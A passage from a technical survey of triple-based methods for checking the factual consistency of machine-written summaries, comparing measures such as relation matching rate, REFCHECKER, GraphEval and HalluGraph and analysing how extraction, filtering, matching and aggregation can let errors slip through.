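or the share of the remaining output triples that also occur in the reference. Suppose that a reference summary about Marlow Labs yields two triples:

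- (Marlow Labs, founded in, 2011)
- (Marlow Labs, sued, Teska)

The output yields three:

- (Marlow Labs, founded in, 2012)
- (Marlow Labs, sued, Teska)
- (Marlow Labs, acquired, Teska)

The filter keeps the founding triple because the reference also has a triple with the subject "Marlow Labs" and the relation "founded in", but the generated triple's object is wrong. It also keeps the lawsuit triple, which matches the reference. It drops the acquisition triple because the reference has no triple in which Marlow Labs acquired anything. One of the two remaining triples is right, so the score is 1/2, compared with 1/3 without the filter.

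The filter exists because a reference summary leaves out much of the source. If the source reported the acquisition, it would be unfair to penalise the output for mentioning it. But the filter also lets an invented acquisition go unpenalised. It can never lower a score, because it removes only triples that the output and the reference do not share.

It also leaves out the swapped roles. "Teska sued Marlow Labs" has Teska as its subject, and the reference contains no triple in which Teska sued anyone, so the calculation omits this error even though a triple can represent it. By contrast, "Marlow Labs sued Norvik" counts as wrong because its subject and relation match the reference and only the object differs.

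Some correct statements also count as wrong. If a reference describes Christopher Simon only as an actor and the output calls him a producer, the subject and the relation "occupation" match but the object does not. The output loses credit even though Simon is both. The measure works best for relations that have only one correct object, such as date of birth.

### Tests of the factual accuracy score

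Goodrich and colleagues first tested the measure on errors they created by taking opening sections from Wikipedia and swapping dates, places or people within each one. In one example, they swapped Barack Obama's birthday and birthplace with the date and place of his wedding, a change that a name look-up would not detect.

They then asked four people to rate the factual accuracy of machine-written summaries from 1 to 5. They used 30 summaries about actors, a topic that suits the extractors, and repeated the exercise with summaries on random topics. The table shows the scores of the altered texts and the rank correlations with the human ratings.

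| Measure | Score of altered texts | Correlation, actors | Correlation, random topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 97.1 | 0.583 | 0.384 |
| ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) | 94.1 | 0.639 | 0.435 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence) | 96.0 | 0.634 | 0.339 |
| Open extraction | 87.3 | 0.258 | 0.128 |
| Classifier for "related or not" | 46.8 | 0.596 | 0.200 |
| Relation classifier | 59.3 | 0.523 | 0.250 |
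| End-to-end | 65.4 | 0.645 | 0.314 |
| End-to-end, after removing sentences without entities | 57.1 | 0.668 | 0.453 |

For the altered texts, Goodrich and colleagues give an expected accuracy of 31 percent. ROUGE scores hardly changed, and open extraction scores changed only a little. The trained extractors came much closer, but their scores of 47 to 65 percent were still too lenient. This target may be wrong, however, because the paper describes the 31 percent as corrupted facts divided by all facts, which would be the share of wrong facts. The correct score would then be 69 percent, and the trained extractors would have been slightly too strict.

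The human ratings give the measure less support. Its best version correlated with them more strongly than ROUGE-2 did, but only by 0.029 on actors and 0.018 on random topics. With 30 texts, a correlation of 0.453 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7, so the experiment is too small to show whether the measure is better than ROUGE-2. The results do suggest that open extraction is a poor basis for the measure, since the version using it came last on both sets.

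The ratings also cannot show whether the filter does harm. The raters were told to consider only claims that the reference supported or refuted, so an invented acquisition would not have lowered their ratings either, as long as the summary contained other claims they could verify.

Low recall is another limitation. The measure can detect a wrong founding year only if the extractor finds the founding triple in both texts. If the extractor finds 61 percent of triples, and its misses in the two texts are independent, it will find both triples only 37 percent of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because the two texts often use similar wording. Goodrich and colleagues add that their extractors were trained on Wikipedia's neutral style and on popular kinds of facts, so they may do worse on other writing, including sentences that negate a relation with "not".

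### The relation matching rate

Zhu, Hinthorn and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization*, compare the output with the source article because, they argue, even a good reference summary may not cover everything important in the article. This comparison also removes the need to write a reference and brings the measure closer to factual consistency in the strict sense. They extract the triples with Stanford's OpenIE, which finds about 165 per article in the CNN/DailyMail news collection.

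Each triple in the output falls into one of three classes:

- A *correct hit* (C) occurs in the article in full.
- A *wrong hit* (W) does not, but the article has a triple with the same relation and either the same subject or the same object.
- A *miss* (M) is any other triple.

The relation matching rate, or RMR, has two versions:

> RMR₁ = 100 × C / (C + W)
>
> RMR₂ = 100 × C / (C + W + M)

RMR₁ excludes unmatched triples, much as Goodrich and colleagues' filter does, while RMR₂ counts them against the output. In the example of the founding year, the lawsuit and the acquisition, if the article yields the same two triples as the reference, there is one triple of each class, so RMR₁ is 50 and RMR₂ is 33.

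The next table shows how each measure treats a single triple when the comparison text contains (Marlow Labs, sued, Teska) and nothing else about lawsuits or acquisitions.

| Triple in the output | Factual accuracy | RMR₁ | RMR₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Marlow Labs, sued, Norvik) | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| (Norvik, sued, Teska) | ignored | wrong | wrong |
| (Marlow Labs, acquired, Teska) | ignored | ignored | wrong |
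| (Teska, sued, Marlow Labs) | ignored | ignored | wrong |
| (Marlow Labs, took legal action against, Teska) | ignored | ignored | wrong |

Only RMR₂ penalises the wrong predicate and the swapped roles, but it also penalises the last triple, which faithfully rewords the source. Open extraction copies the relation's wording from the sentence, so exact matching cannot distinguish a new fact from a paraphrase of an old one. Ignoring unmatched triples avoids penalising paraphrases but misses invented facts.

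The results on CNN/DailyMail suggest that paraphrase, along with faulty extraction, has a large effect on the scores. Summaries by UniLM, a language model from 2019, had an RMR₁ of 60.0 and an RMR₂ of 39.6, which implies that about a third of their triples were misses. Yet human raters gave UniLM's summaries an average of 2.65 out of 3 for factual consistency. They would probably have given lower scores if a third of the triples had been made up.

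Zhu and colleagues used the measure to evaluate their own summariser, FASum, which scored 65.0 and 46.0. The comparison may favour FASum, because it also receives the article's OpenIE triples as input, and the same tool extracts the triples used for scoring. Human raters also put it ahead of UniLM, though by a smaller margin, 2.74 to 2.65. The correlation between the relation matching rate and the human scores was 0.43. The raters agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, so even a very good measure could not have matched their scores closely.

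## Language models as triple extractors and checkers

The relation matching rate penalises "Marlow Labs took legal action against Teska" when the source has "sued", because it compares triples word for word. Newer checkers avoid this by using one language model to extract triples from the output and a second to judge whether the source supports each triple. The second can be a general language model that follows written instructions, or an *entailment model*, a smaller model trained on pairs of texts to decide whether the first implies the second. Either should recognise that suing a company is a form of legal action.

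Language models have also made extraction simpler, because they need only a prompt, with no fixed list of relations or labelled training data. *GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt with three steps: find the entities, merge expressions that refer to the same entity, and list the relations between entities as triples. Older pipelines needed a separate tool for each step. The prompt also includes an instruction not to split related information into separate triples, because this could change the meaning. That instruction is hard to follow for a dated lawsuit, because a triple that records who sued whom has no room for the year.

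### Source triples or source text

The checker can compare the output's triples with triples from the source or with the source text itself. For example, the output may yield the triple (Marlow Labs, took legal action against, Teska). In the first design, the extractor also processes the source, and the checker searches the resulting triples for an equivalent, such as (Marlow Labs, sued, Teska). In the second design, the checker receives the output triple and the four sentences of the source.

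Comparing triples with triples can show an editor which fact in the source conflicts with which fact in the output, but both sets must be extracted correctly. If the extractor leaves the lawsuit out of the source's triples, a correct statement about it in the output looks invented. Comparing the output's triples with the source text avoids this problem, although the judge then has to find the relevant passage, which is harder in a long document.

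### REFCHECKER

REFCHECKER, which Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-Centric Hallucination Detection*, built at Amazon, compares output triples with the source text. They illustrate it with a sentence that credits the song "I Ran (So Far Away)" to the English new wave band A Flock of Seagulls and wrongly gives the year as 1983. The sentence becomes three triples:

- (I Ran, originally performed by, A Flock of Seagulls)
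- (I Ran, released in, 1983)
- (A Flock of Seagulls, is, English new wave band)

Only the second triple contains the wrong year, so the checker can flag that triple alone. The example also shows the risk that extraction changes the predicate. In the sentence, the band performed the song in 1983, but in the triple, the song was released that year. A source could support one version but not the other.

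The checker gives each triple one of the usual three verdicts, using "neutral" when the source doesn't settle the claim. For the checker, Hu and colleagues tried OpenAI's GPT-4, two smaller entailment models, and classifiers that take the internal activations of Mistral 7B, a small open model, as input. The entailment models accept only short inputs, so REFCHECKER splits a long source into pieces and combines the verdicts from each piece.

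To test the system, they chose 300 difficult tasks. In a hundred of them, a model answered a question from memory, and the checker used a reference answer as the source. Another hundred supplied passages retrieved from the web, and the last hundred supplied a document to summarise or answer questions about. Seven language models wrote 2,100 responses, from which Anthropic's Claude 2 extracted about 11,000 triples. Human annotators gave each triple a verdict. For 23 percent of the triples, two annotators each gave a verdict, and they agreed on 95 percent of those.

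The table shows how closely each checker's rate of unsupported claims per response correlated with the human rate. FActScore and FacTool split a response into short claims, and SelfCheckGPT compares the response with others that the same model gives to the same question.

| Checker | Answers from memory | Retrieved passages | Supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFCHECKER, GPT-4 for both steps | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
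| REFCHECKER, open models only | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| FacTool | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| FActScore | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

REFCHECKER leads in every column, but its correlation is lowest for supplied documents, the setting closest to checking a summary. Hu and colleagues report that it beats the best alternative by 18.2 to 27.2 points. The larger figure compares it with FacTool on supplied documents, but SelfCheckGPT scored higher than FacTool in that setting. REFCHECKER's lead over SelfCheckGPT there is 18.4 points. The baselines also differ from REFCHECKER in their prompts and checking procedures, so we can't tell from the table how much of the lead comes from using triples.

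In a second experiment, which addresses that question more directly, six checkers judged the same responses as a whole, by sentence, by short claim and by triple. Each response then received the worst verdict on any of its parts. Hu and colleagues scored the results by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three verdicts so that rare verdicts count as much as common ones. Compared with judging the whole response, judging by sentence scored about 5 points higher and judging by triple about 10 points higher. Short claims scored 3.5 points lower than sentences, which Hu and colleagues attribute partly to overlap between the claims and to poor extraction, since it is hard to define what a short claim should contain.

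However, the experiment probably makes triples look better than they are. The annotators labelled triples, so the correct verdict for a response presumably comes from those labels. If Claude 2 left an error out when it wrote the triples, the answer key is missing that error too, and a checker that found it by reading the whole response would be marked wrong.

Even when the triples were given, GPT-4 as a checker judged only about 75 percent of them correctly, averaged over the three settings, and the best classifier 81 percent. Hu and colleagues noticed that checkers sometimes relied on their internal knowledge and labeled a triple supported or contradicted when the reference text did neither.

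### GraphEval and GraphEval+

GraphEval uses the same design with a simpler decision rule. Claude 2 extracts triples from the output alone. An entailment model then compares each triple with the source text and estimates the probability that the triple is inconsistent with it. If this probability exceeds 0.5 for any triple, GraphEval rejects the whole output and reports the triples responsible.

Because extracting triples is an extra step before an existing model, Sansford and colleagues could run each entailment model with and without it. They used three collections of machine-written news summaries that people had checked for consistency. SummEval has 1,600 summaries and QAGS-C has 235, both of CNN/DailyMail articles, and QAGS-X has 239 of XSum articles. The scores are *balanced accuracy*, the average of the percentage of consistent summaries accepted and the percentage of inconsistent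 ones rejected, so guessing gives 50.

| Entailment model | SummEval | QAGS-C | QAGS-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 66.0 | 63.5 | 75.5 |
| HHEM with triples | 71.5 | 72.2 | 75.2 |
| TRUE | 61.3 | 61.8 | 72.6 |
| TRUE with triples | 72.4 | 71.7 | 73.9 |
| TrueTeacher | 74.9 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
| TrueTeacher with triples | 79.2 | 78.1 | 79.6 |

The average gain, weighted by collection size, was 6.2 points, with a standard error of 1.3. There was almost no gain on QAGS-X. Its summaries average only 18 words, compared with 49 and 63 in the other two collections, and Sansford and colleagues suggest that such short texts rarely contain several facts to separate. They add that extraction may lose some detail from a short sentence.

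The choice of entailment model mattered more than the use of triples. TrueTeacher without triples beat both other models with triples on all three collections. It also gained less from triples than TRUE did, which suggests that triples help stronger models less.

Part of the gain may come from the decision rule. Sansford and colleagues used the same cutoff of 0.5 with and without triples, but a summary with six triples has six chances to exceed it, so the versions with triples probably reject more summaries. If the versions without triples were too lenient at 0.5, lowering their cutoff might have produced some of the same improvement.

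*Graphing the Truth* (Agrawal, 2025) presents GraphEval+, which extracts triples from both the source and the output, finds the source triples closest in meaning to each output triple, and gives the entailment model only those. The aim was to keep the model's input short when the source is long. On SummEval, HHEM's balanced accuracy fell to 53.0 with this method, barely above chance, from 66.0 without triples.

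Agrawal attributes the fall to GraphEval+ counting every failed extraction as a hallucination, so it may not reflect a flaw in the design itself. The fall may also occur because the closest source triples sometimes leave out information the entailment model needs, for example when a fact depends on two sentences.

Agrawal also tried keeping whole sentences and replacing only pronouns and other references with the names they stand for. This method scored 67.0 when HHEM checked each sentence alone and 70.0 when HHEM was also given the sentences before and after it. The second score is only 1.5 points below GraphEval's, although the method uses no triples.

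Comparing triples with triples can work better when a language model does the comparison. *Open Information Extraction for Fact-Checking Large Language Models* (Osmanaj, 2025), a TU Wien thesis, uses one to compare triples from answers to biomedical questions with triples from the source texts. The test errors were artificial and deliberately subtle. In one illustration, an answer states that a thyroid hormone receptor acts through a DNA element called LXRE3, while the source names LXRE1 and LXRE2. The best prompt reached a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.81, which average to a balanced accuracy of about 85 percent. The texts and errors differ too much to compare that figure with the 53.0 for GraphEval+, but it suggests that source triples are not useless in themselves.

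### HalluGraph

HalluGraph, the checker for legal documents, also compares triples with triples, but it calculates its scores by matching instead of asking a model for a verdict. For an answer to a user's question, Noël and colleagues calculate *entity grounding* (EG), the share of names that match a name in the source or in the question, and *relation preservation* (RP), the same share for triples. Their weighted average is

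> CFI = α × EG + (1 − α) × RP

where α is usually about 0.7. If the extractor finds no triples in the answer, RP is undefined and drops out of the score.

The table shows the formula's results with α = 0.7 for three one-sentence answers about Marlow Labs. The results hold if the extractor finds one triple in each answer, treats the year as a name and makes no mistakes, and if the question adds no relevant names or triples.

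| Answer | EG | RP | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Marlow Labs sued Teska in 2019." | 3/3 | 1/1 | 1.00 |
| "Marlow Labs sued Norvik in 2019." | 2/3 | 0/1 | 0.47 |
| "Teska sued Marlow Labs in 2019." | 3/3 | 0/1 | 0.70 |

Swapping the roles lowers the score, but the penalty shrinks quickly as answers get longer. If the reversed lawsuit is the only mistake among ten triples, RP is 0.9 and the overall score is 0.97.

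A checker can also miss errors if it counts names and triples from the question as support. If a user asks why Norvik sued Marlow Labs and the answer repeats the claim, the checker accepts both the name and the triple because they match the question, even though the source never mentions Norvik.

Noël and colleagues tested HalluGraph on 550 question-and-answer pairs about 25 commercial leases and 550 about 25 appeal court opinions. They made the faulty answers by replacing names, such as "Westfield Properties LLC" with "Parkview Realty Inc.", or by adding contradictions such as inconsistent calculations. They compared HalluGraph with an entailment model and BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning.

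| Data | HalluGraph | Entailment model | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Court opinions | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

The figures are AUROC scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. HalluGraph clearly beats the entailment model on court opinions but hardly beats it on leases. Most of its success comes from checking names, since entity grounding alone reached 0.87, relation preservation alone 0.65, and the two together 0.89.

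This result fits the test data, since a replaced company name is the kind of error that entity grounding detects. Noël and colleagues argue that relation preservation would catch a contract summary that swaps the tenant and the landlord, but neither of their two methods for making faulty answers specifically swaps roles. The weak score for relations therefore doesn't show how well HalluGraph would detect such swaps.

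The method also needs long texts with many names. On TruthfulQA, a set of short general questions, it scored 0.42, worse than guessing, because more than 70 percent of the examples produced empty or nearly empty sets of triples. Even in the leases, the extractor, an 8-billion-parameter model, missed names in complicated clauses, and the score on a subset with such clauses fell to 0.85.

### Checking without a source

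Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, use triples when no source is available. They ask the same model the same question several times and check whether each triple from the first answer recurs in the others. In the simplest version, the suspicion score of a triple f is

> H(f) = 1 − (number of other answers that contain f) / (number of other answers)

A triple that recurs in 5 of 20 other answers scores 0.75. Other versions ask a language model whether the triples or the text of each of those answers support the triple. To make matching easier, the extractor receives the entities and relations from the first answer when it processes the others.

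FactSelfCheck finds faulty sentences about as well as the leading methods of this kind. Its main advantage was in correcting text. When Sawczyn and colleagues gave a model the suspect triples and asked it to revise the text, factual content rose by 35.5 percent over a baseline, compared with 10.6 percent when they gave it whole suspect sentences. However, the method doesn't measure factual consistency, because a model can repeat the same unsupported claim in every answer.

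### How accurate the extracted triples are

All these systems depend on triples that match the text they came from. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to grade four extractors, after checking on 30 examples that its grades agreed with people's more than 90 percent of the time. With GPT-4 as the extractor, 92 percent of the triples were faithful to the text, and the triples covered 89 percent of its claims. A version of Mistral 7B trained for the task scored 91 and 85 percent on the same measures and took 1.7 seconds per text, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4.

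Two audits from 2026 looked at newer extractors, though neither was part of a consistency checker. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, built an agent that researches a topic on the web and stores what it finds as triples. They examined all 6,014 triples from the first round of 100 research tasks and classed 2.4 percent as anomalous:

- 1.48 percent were related to the evidence, but the evidence did not state them directly.
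- 0.65 percent had no basis in the evidence.
- 0.27 percent distorted the direction or meaning of a relation.

In one of the distorted triples, the misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people in Middle Eastern and North African media "exacerbates" legal barriers for transgender people. In the evidence, the barriers caused the misrepresentation, and the agent later changed the relation to "results from". A consistency checker doesn't do a later round of research, so it can't correct such an error this way.

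In *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas*, Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues (2026) found many more flaws in a smaller sample. Their system, TRACE-KG, uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to turn articles into triples. A separate judge then tests whether the triples support statements drawn from the same articles. The researchers inspected 32 triples from tests that succeeded and 32 from tests that failed, comparing each part of a triple with the passage it came from. The table shows how many triples were fully accurate.

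| Part of the triple | Successful tests | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 30 of 32 | 27 of 32 |
| Relation | 28 of 32 | 23 of 32 |
| Object | 30 of 32 | 27 of 32 |

In the failed tests, 9 of the 96 parts were too general and 6 were distorted, for instance because the extractor dropped a condition, while only 4 were fabricated. The relation was the least accurate part in both groups, so the extractor tends to identify the participants correctly but describe the relation between them vaguely.

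The two audits' results are more consistent than they appear. Half of the smaller sample came from failed tests, where one would expect more bad triples. Abolhasani and colleagues also counted a relation as flawed if it was broader than the source, while Shi and colleagues may not have, since such a relation can still be true. The small sample also makes the estimate imprecise, as four flawed relations out of 32 in the successful tests is compatible with a true rate from about 4 to 29 percent.

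Neither audit counts facts that the extractor left out. The wider TRACE-KG experiment gives some idea of how many are missing, because every test statement comes from the article and so the article's triples should support it. Stanford's OpenIE, the 2015 tool used to compute the relation matching rate, passed 56 percent of the tests, and TRACE-KG passed 90 percent. On a subset of 25 articles, the pass rate ranged from 75 percent with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 91 percent with GPT-5. Some failures may come from the search for relevant triples rather than from the extraction.

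Another system, AutoSchemaKG, scored above 95 percent, but partly by copying stretches of the article into its entity names, which averaged 6.6 words compared with 2.4 for TRACE-KG. The best retention came from the triples most like ordinary sentences. Adding detail to the triples also helped. TRACE-KG attaches conditions such as time and place to its relations, and its score on the subset fell from 91 to 82 percent without them.

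In *TRIAGE*, TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026) note that including examples in a prompt improves the format of the triples but leads the model to overproduce relations like those in the examples and miss others. The same text can also yield different triples in different runs, so two runs of a checker could disagree about an output even if the judge always returned the same verdict for the same triple.

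### Whether splitting the text helps

The argument for splitting text into triples is that a judge can overlook one wrong detail more easily in a long text than in a triple. The gains of about 10 points for REFCHECKER and 6 for GraphEval support this, with the reservations above. Small units also help with repairs. In a follow-up experiment, Sansford and colleagues had a language model correct each flagged triple against the source and then change only the matching part of the summary. In seven of nine comparisons, this removed more of the detected errors than asking the model to fix the summary directly. But the experiment used the same checker to find the errors and to test whether they were gone, so an error it could not detect would not count against either method.

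The case against is that every additional unit can introduce a new mistake. Suppose that each triple from a fully consistent output has a probability f of causing a false alarm, independently of the others, and that one alarm is enough to reject the output. With n triples, the chance of a wrong rejection is

> 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 5 percent, this comes to 23 percent for 5 triples and 64 percent for 20. Bad extraction alone can matter. At the 2.4 percent rate that Shi and colleagues found, a text with 20 triples has a 38 percent chance of containing at least one anomalous triple, although not every such triple would cause an alarm. Extraction can also drop an error before the triples reach the judge, whereas a judge given the whole text might detect it.

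Short claims did worse than full sentences in the REFCHECKER comparison, so small size alone is no advantage. GraphEval's triples helped little with one-sentence summaries, and Agrawal's full sentences came close to GraphEval on longer summaries. Splitting the output seems to help most when it contains many facts and the judge is weak.

Today's judges are much stronger than those of 2024, so the older gains are a poor guide. The nearest recent comparison is Rykov and colleagues' test of Enoki, described earlier. Enoki ranked suspicious entities hardly better than a direct prompt to GPT-5.2 but did much better on the measure that rewards few false alarms. The task in that test was to identify which entity is wrong, which suits small units. A strong model that reads the whole text may well need no triples to simply accept or reject a summary.

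Checking larger units also usually takes less computation. Responses in the REFCHECKER data contain about five triples on average, so judging each triple separately means processing the source about five times instead of once, in addition to extracting the triples. GraphEval limits computation by giving the large language model only the output and using an entailment model to check the triples against the source. With HHEM, which needs less than 1 gigabyte of memory, it scored 71.5 on SummEval. TrueTeacher scored 74.9 without any extraction but needs about 45 gigabytes, so triples can still be useful when the judge has to be small.

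Extracting triples from the source takes more computation, since the source is usually far longer than the output. Agrawal reports about eight hours for GraphEval+ on SummEval and about 30 minutes for the method with full sentences. Over 1,600 summaries, that is roughly 18 seconds per summary compared with one second. The extra computation is easier to justify when a system reuses the triples. The research agent by Shi and colleagues also used them to decide what to search for next, and extracting and maintaining them took about 224,000 tokens per report, or 9 percent of the total.

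## Why an error can disappear before it is checked

A better judge cannot recover what the extractor has left out. If the extractor turns the false sentence "The court did not dismiss the case" into (court, dismissed, case), the judge correctly accepts the triple because the source supports it, and the false sentence passes the check.

### The argument

Let y be the output, s the source and E(y) the units that the extractor takes from the output. A checker that works only with these units computes its verdict as V(E(y), s). The argument has two premises:

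1. The verdict depends on the output only through E(y).
2. Some supported output y₁ and some unsupported output y₂ yield the same units, so E(y₁) = E(y₂).

V therefore gives y₁ and y₂ the same verdict: V(E(y₁), s) = V(E(y₂), s). Since y₁ should pass and y₂ should fail, the verdict is wrong for one of them. This holds for any V, even one that judges triples perfectly.

In the running example, y₁ could be "The court dismissed the case in 2021" and y₂ could be "The court did not dismiss the case in 2021". If the extractor keeps only the main verb and its two arguments, both sentences become (court, dismissed, case). The checker then either passes the false sentence or flags the true one.

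A language model that sometimes changes its verdict does no better. If it accepts the triple with probability p, it is wrong about y₂ with probability p and about y₁ with probability 1 − p. Averaged over the pair, it is right half the time. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) likewise warns that if a claim is split incorrectly, even optimal verdicts on the parts may produce a wrong verdict on the whole claim.

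The argument proves that some errors get through, but not how many, and there are checkers for which one of the premises fails.

### Checkers that also receive the sentence

If the judge gets the original sentence along with the triple, it can detect the missing "not". *DnDScore* (2024) partly does this by showing the judge each short claim with a longer version that restores context from the text. This helps only if the longer version includes what is missing from the short claim.

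In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) measured how much the full sentence helps. Their basic method divides a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and looks for evidence on each part. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, this was less accurate than asking the model about the whole claim. The largest drop was from 88.7 to 61.1 percent, for Google's Gemma 2 9B on FEVER, a collection of short claims. When the model then reviewed its verdict against the full claim, accuracy rose to 78.7 percent. Across the ten combinations where accuracy fell, the review recovered 53 percent of the loss.

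The fixed slots seem to have lowered scores more than the splitting itself. When Dey and Collomosse split the same claims into atomic claims instead, Gemma scored 93.3 percent on FEVER, higher than its score on whole claims.

A checker can also judge whole claims without splitting them. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims into atomic ones made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed results for smaller models, while taking two to four times as much computation. Seeing the full sentence makes it possible for a judge to detect an error, but the judge can still miss it. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a claim with several parts was left whole, the model tended to accept it on evidence for only some of those parts.

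### Units that keep the difference

Whether the second premise holds depends on the extractor. If the extractor writes "did not dismiss" as the relation, the two sentences about the court produce different triples, and a competent judge can tell them apart. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) uses a unit longer than a triple, with seven slots, including slots for negation, time and place. *TriQua* (2026) lets the extractor attach labelled details to a triple, so it can record the year of the lawsuit.

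Each added slot distinguishes some pairs of sentences that would yield the same plain triple, but other pairs still yield the same units. For example, none of the seven slots holds a cause, so "The court dismissed the case because Finch had resigned" can yield the same units as two separate statements about the dismissal and the resignation.

Some checkers lose information by design. A name check does not record predicates, and an extractor whose fixed schema lacks a relation for lawsuits cannot record who sued whom. An extractor that chooses its own wording could in principle preserve any sentence, if only by copying it whole, so the important question is how often it fails to. *KGCQual* (2026) cites studies in which leading open extraction tools got negation wrong in up to 40 percent of cases.

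Choi, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *SocraticKG*, give broader figures for language models. They extracted triples from 100 articles and tested whether the triples preserved 1,500 facts, 15 from each article. The share varied with the method and the model:

| Method | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Extract triples directly | 66.5% | 86.8% |
| List the entities first, then relate them (KGGen) | 44.3% | 69.1% |
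| Write questions and answers first, then extract (SocraticKG) | 73.4% | 96.3% |

KGGen does worst because it loses a fact if the model fails to list one of that fact's entities at the start. The highest figures all come from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, so current models probably lose less.

These percentages are rough. The judge received only the part of the graph that a search returned, so some failures may come from the search. The test also covers only true facts, and extractors may lose errors at a different rate than they lose true facts. The results seem repeatable, since KGGen with GPT-4o preserved about 66 percent of the facts both here and in *KGGen* (Mo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the test.

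### Four places where an error can be lost

An error can disappear as early as extraction. Hu and colleagues, who built REFCHECKER, give the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022. Similarly, if the year in "Marlow Labs sued Teska in 2018" is wrong, an extractor that drops the year removes the error. Losing an error can also raise the score. If two of an output's ten claims are wrong, it should score 0.80, but if the extractor misses one of those two, it scores 8/9, or 0.89. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) criticises earlier work for attributing such scores entirely to the quality of the text.

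An error that reaches a triple can still disappear when the program filters or normalises its triples. Choi and colleagues discard any triple with an ambiguous pronoun. If an output adds "It later acquired Teska" and the extractor can't resolve "it", the invented acquisition is never checked. Goodrich and colleagues' filter, described earlier, would ignore it even with the name filled in. Normalising can hide an error by merging different relations. KGGen merges close synonyms and differences of tense by default, so "will dismiss" may become the same relation as "dismissed", and an output that puts the dismissal in the future would then match the source. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that KGGen sometimes merges too much. KGGen and Choi and colleagues' program build graphs for other purposes, but a checker that used them would miss these errors.

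Matching can hide an error when it accepts triples that are merely similar. *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (2026) describes an analysis that turns each triple into a sentence and represents the sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. If the lists for two triples are similar enough, the program treats the triples as equivalent and removes them before it looks for errors. "Teska sued Marlow Labs" and "Marlow Labs sued Teska" share every word, so with a low similarity threshold the program could remove both triples and miss the swapped roles.

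Matching also depends on which evidence the judge receives. On one dataset in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims raised the F1 score by about 0.06 when each part came with its own evidence, but made almost no difference when every part came with the same evidence.

Finally, combining the verdicts can hide an error that the judge has found. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) takes the harmonic mean of the scores for a text's claims and accepts the text if the mean exceeds 0.5. It doesn't use the lowest score because a single mistake by the judge can make that score misleading. Suppose an output about Marlow Labs has three correct claims that score 0.95 each and a swapped lawsuit that scores 0.30. The harmonic mean is 4 / (3/0.95 + 1/0.30) = 0.62, so the output passes.

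The same study suggests how much bad splitting can matter. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on a set of ChatGPT answers was 65.3 percent for whole answers, but 57.9 percent when a method that aims for very small claims split each answer into almost nine claims on average. Hu, Long and Wang then had a model look for splitting errors and revise the claims, which raised accuracy to 67.0 percent. Some of this gain may have come from better evidence rather than restored content, because each claim was also used as a web search query, and clearer claims probably found better evidence.

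### An upper limit on detection

A check detects an error only if the error gets past all four places. Let

- a be the share of errors that extraction preserves in at least one unit,
- b the share of those that remain after filtering and normalisation,
- c the share of those that the matching step flags,
- d the share of those that still affect the final verdict.

The share of errors detected is then a × b × c × d. Since d cannot exceed 1, this is at most a × b × c. With the invented figures a = 0.80, b = 0.90 and c = 0.85, the limit is

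> 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.61

Even if the final verdict reflected every flagged error, the check would miss 39 percent of all errors. A perfect judge would raise the maximum share caught to 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, while perfect extraction would raise it to 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.77. In this example, improving the extractor would help more than improving the judge.

The calculation requires each rate to be a share of the errors that got past the previous step. If researchers instead test each step separately on all errors, they can't multiply the results, because the steps may lose the same errors or different ones. With separate rates of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.85, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.80.

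The limit also applies to locating the error. A checker may reject a faulty output because of a false alarm about another sentence, which would send an editor to the wrong place. The average rate at which errors survive extraction can also be misleading, since an extractor might preserve nearly every wrong name but lose most invented causes.

### False alarms from the source side

When a checker extracts triples from the source as well, facts can be lost there too, and correct statements then look unsupported.

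Choi and colleagues found that the best model preserved 86.8 percent of an article's facts by direct extraction. Suppose each correct statement in an output needs its own triple from the source, and losses are independent. An output with ten correct statements then has a probability of 1 − 0.868¹⁰, or 76 percent, of causing at least one false alarm. At SocraticKG's 96.3 percent, the probability is still 31 percent. The risk for summaries is probably lower, because they focus on an article's main facts, which an extractor is less likely to miss.

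Searching the source triples, as Agrawal's GraphEval+ does, can have the same effect, because the check can't use a supporting triple that the search misses.

Extraction from the source can hide errors too. If a source states that the court may dismiss the case and the extractor records (court, dismissed, case), an output that reports the dismissal as a fact will pass the check.

### No accepted test for splitting a sentence

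A safe way to split a sentence into units meets two conditions. The sentence must entail every unit, so the extractor has added nothing, and the units together must entail the sentence, so it has lost nothing. If the source then supports every unit, it also supports the sentence, at least where entailment is strict enough to carry over from one step to the next. Reducing "Marlow Labs sued Teska in 2018" to (Marlow Labs, sued, Teska) meets the first condition but not the second, because the triple omits the year.

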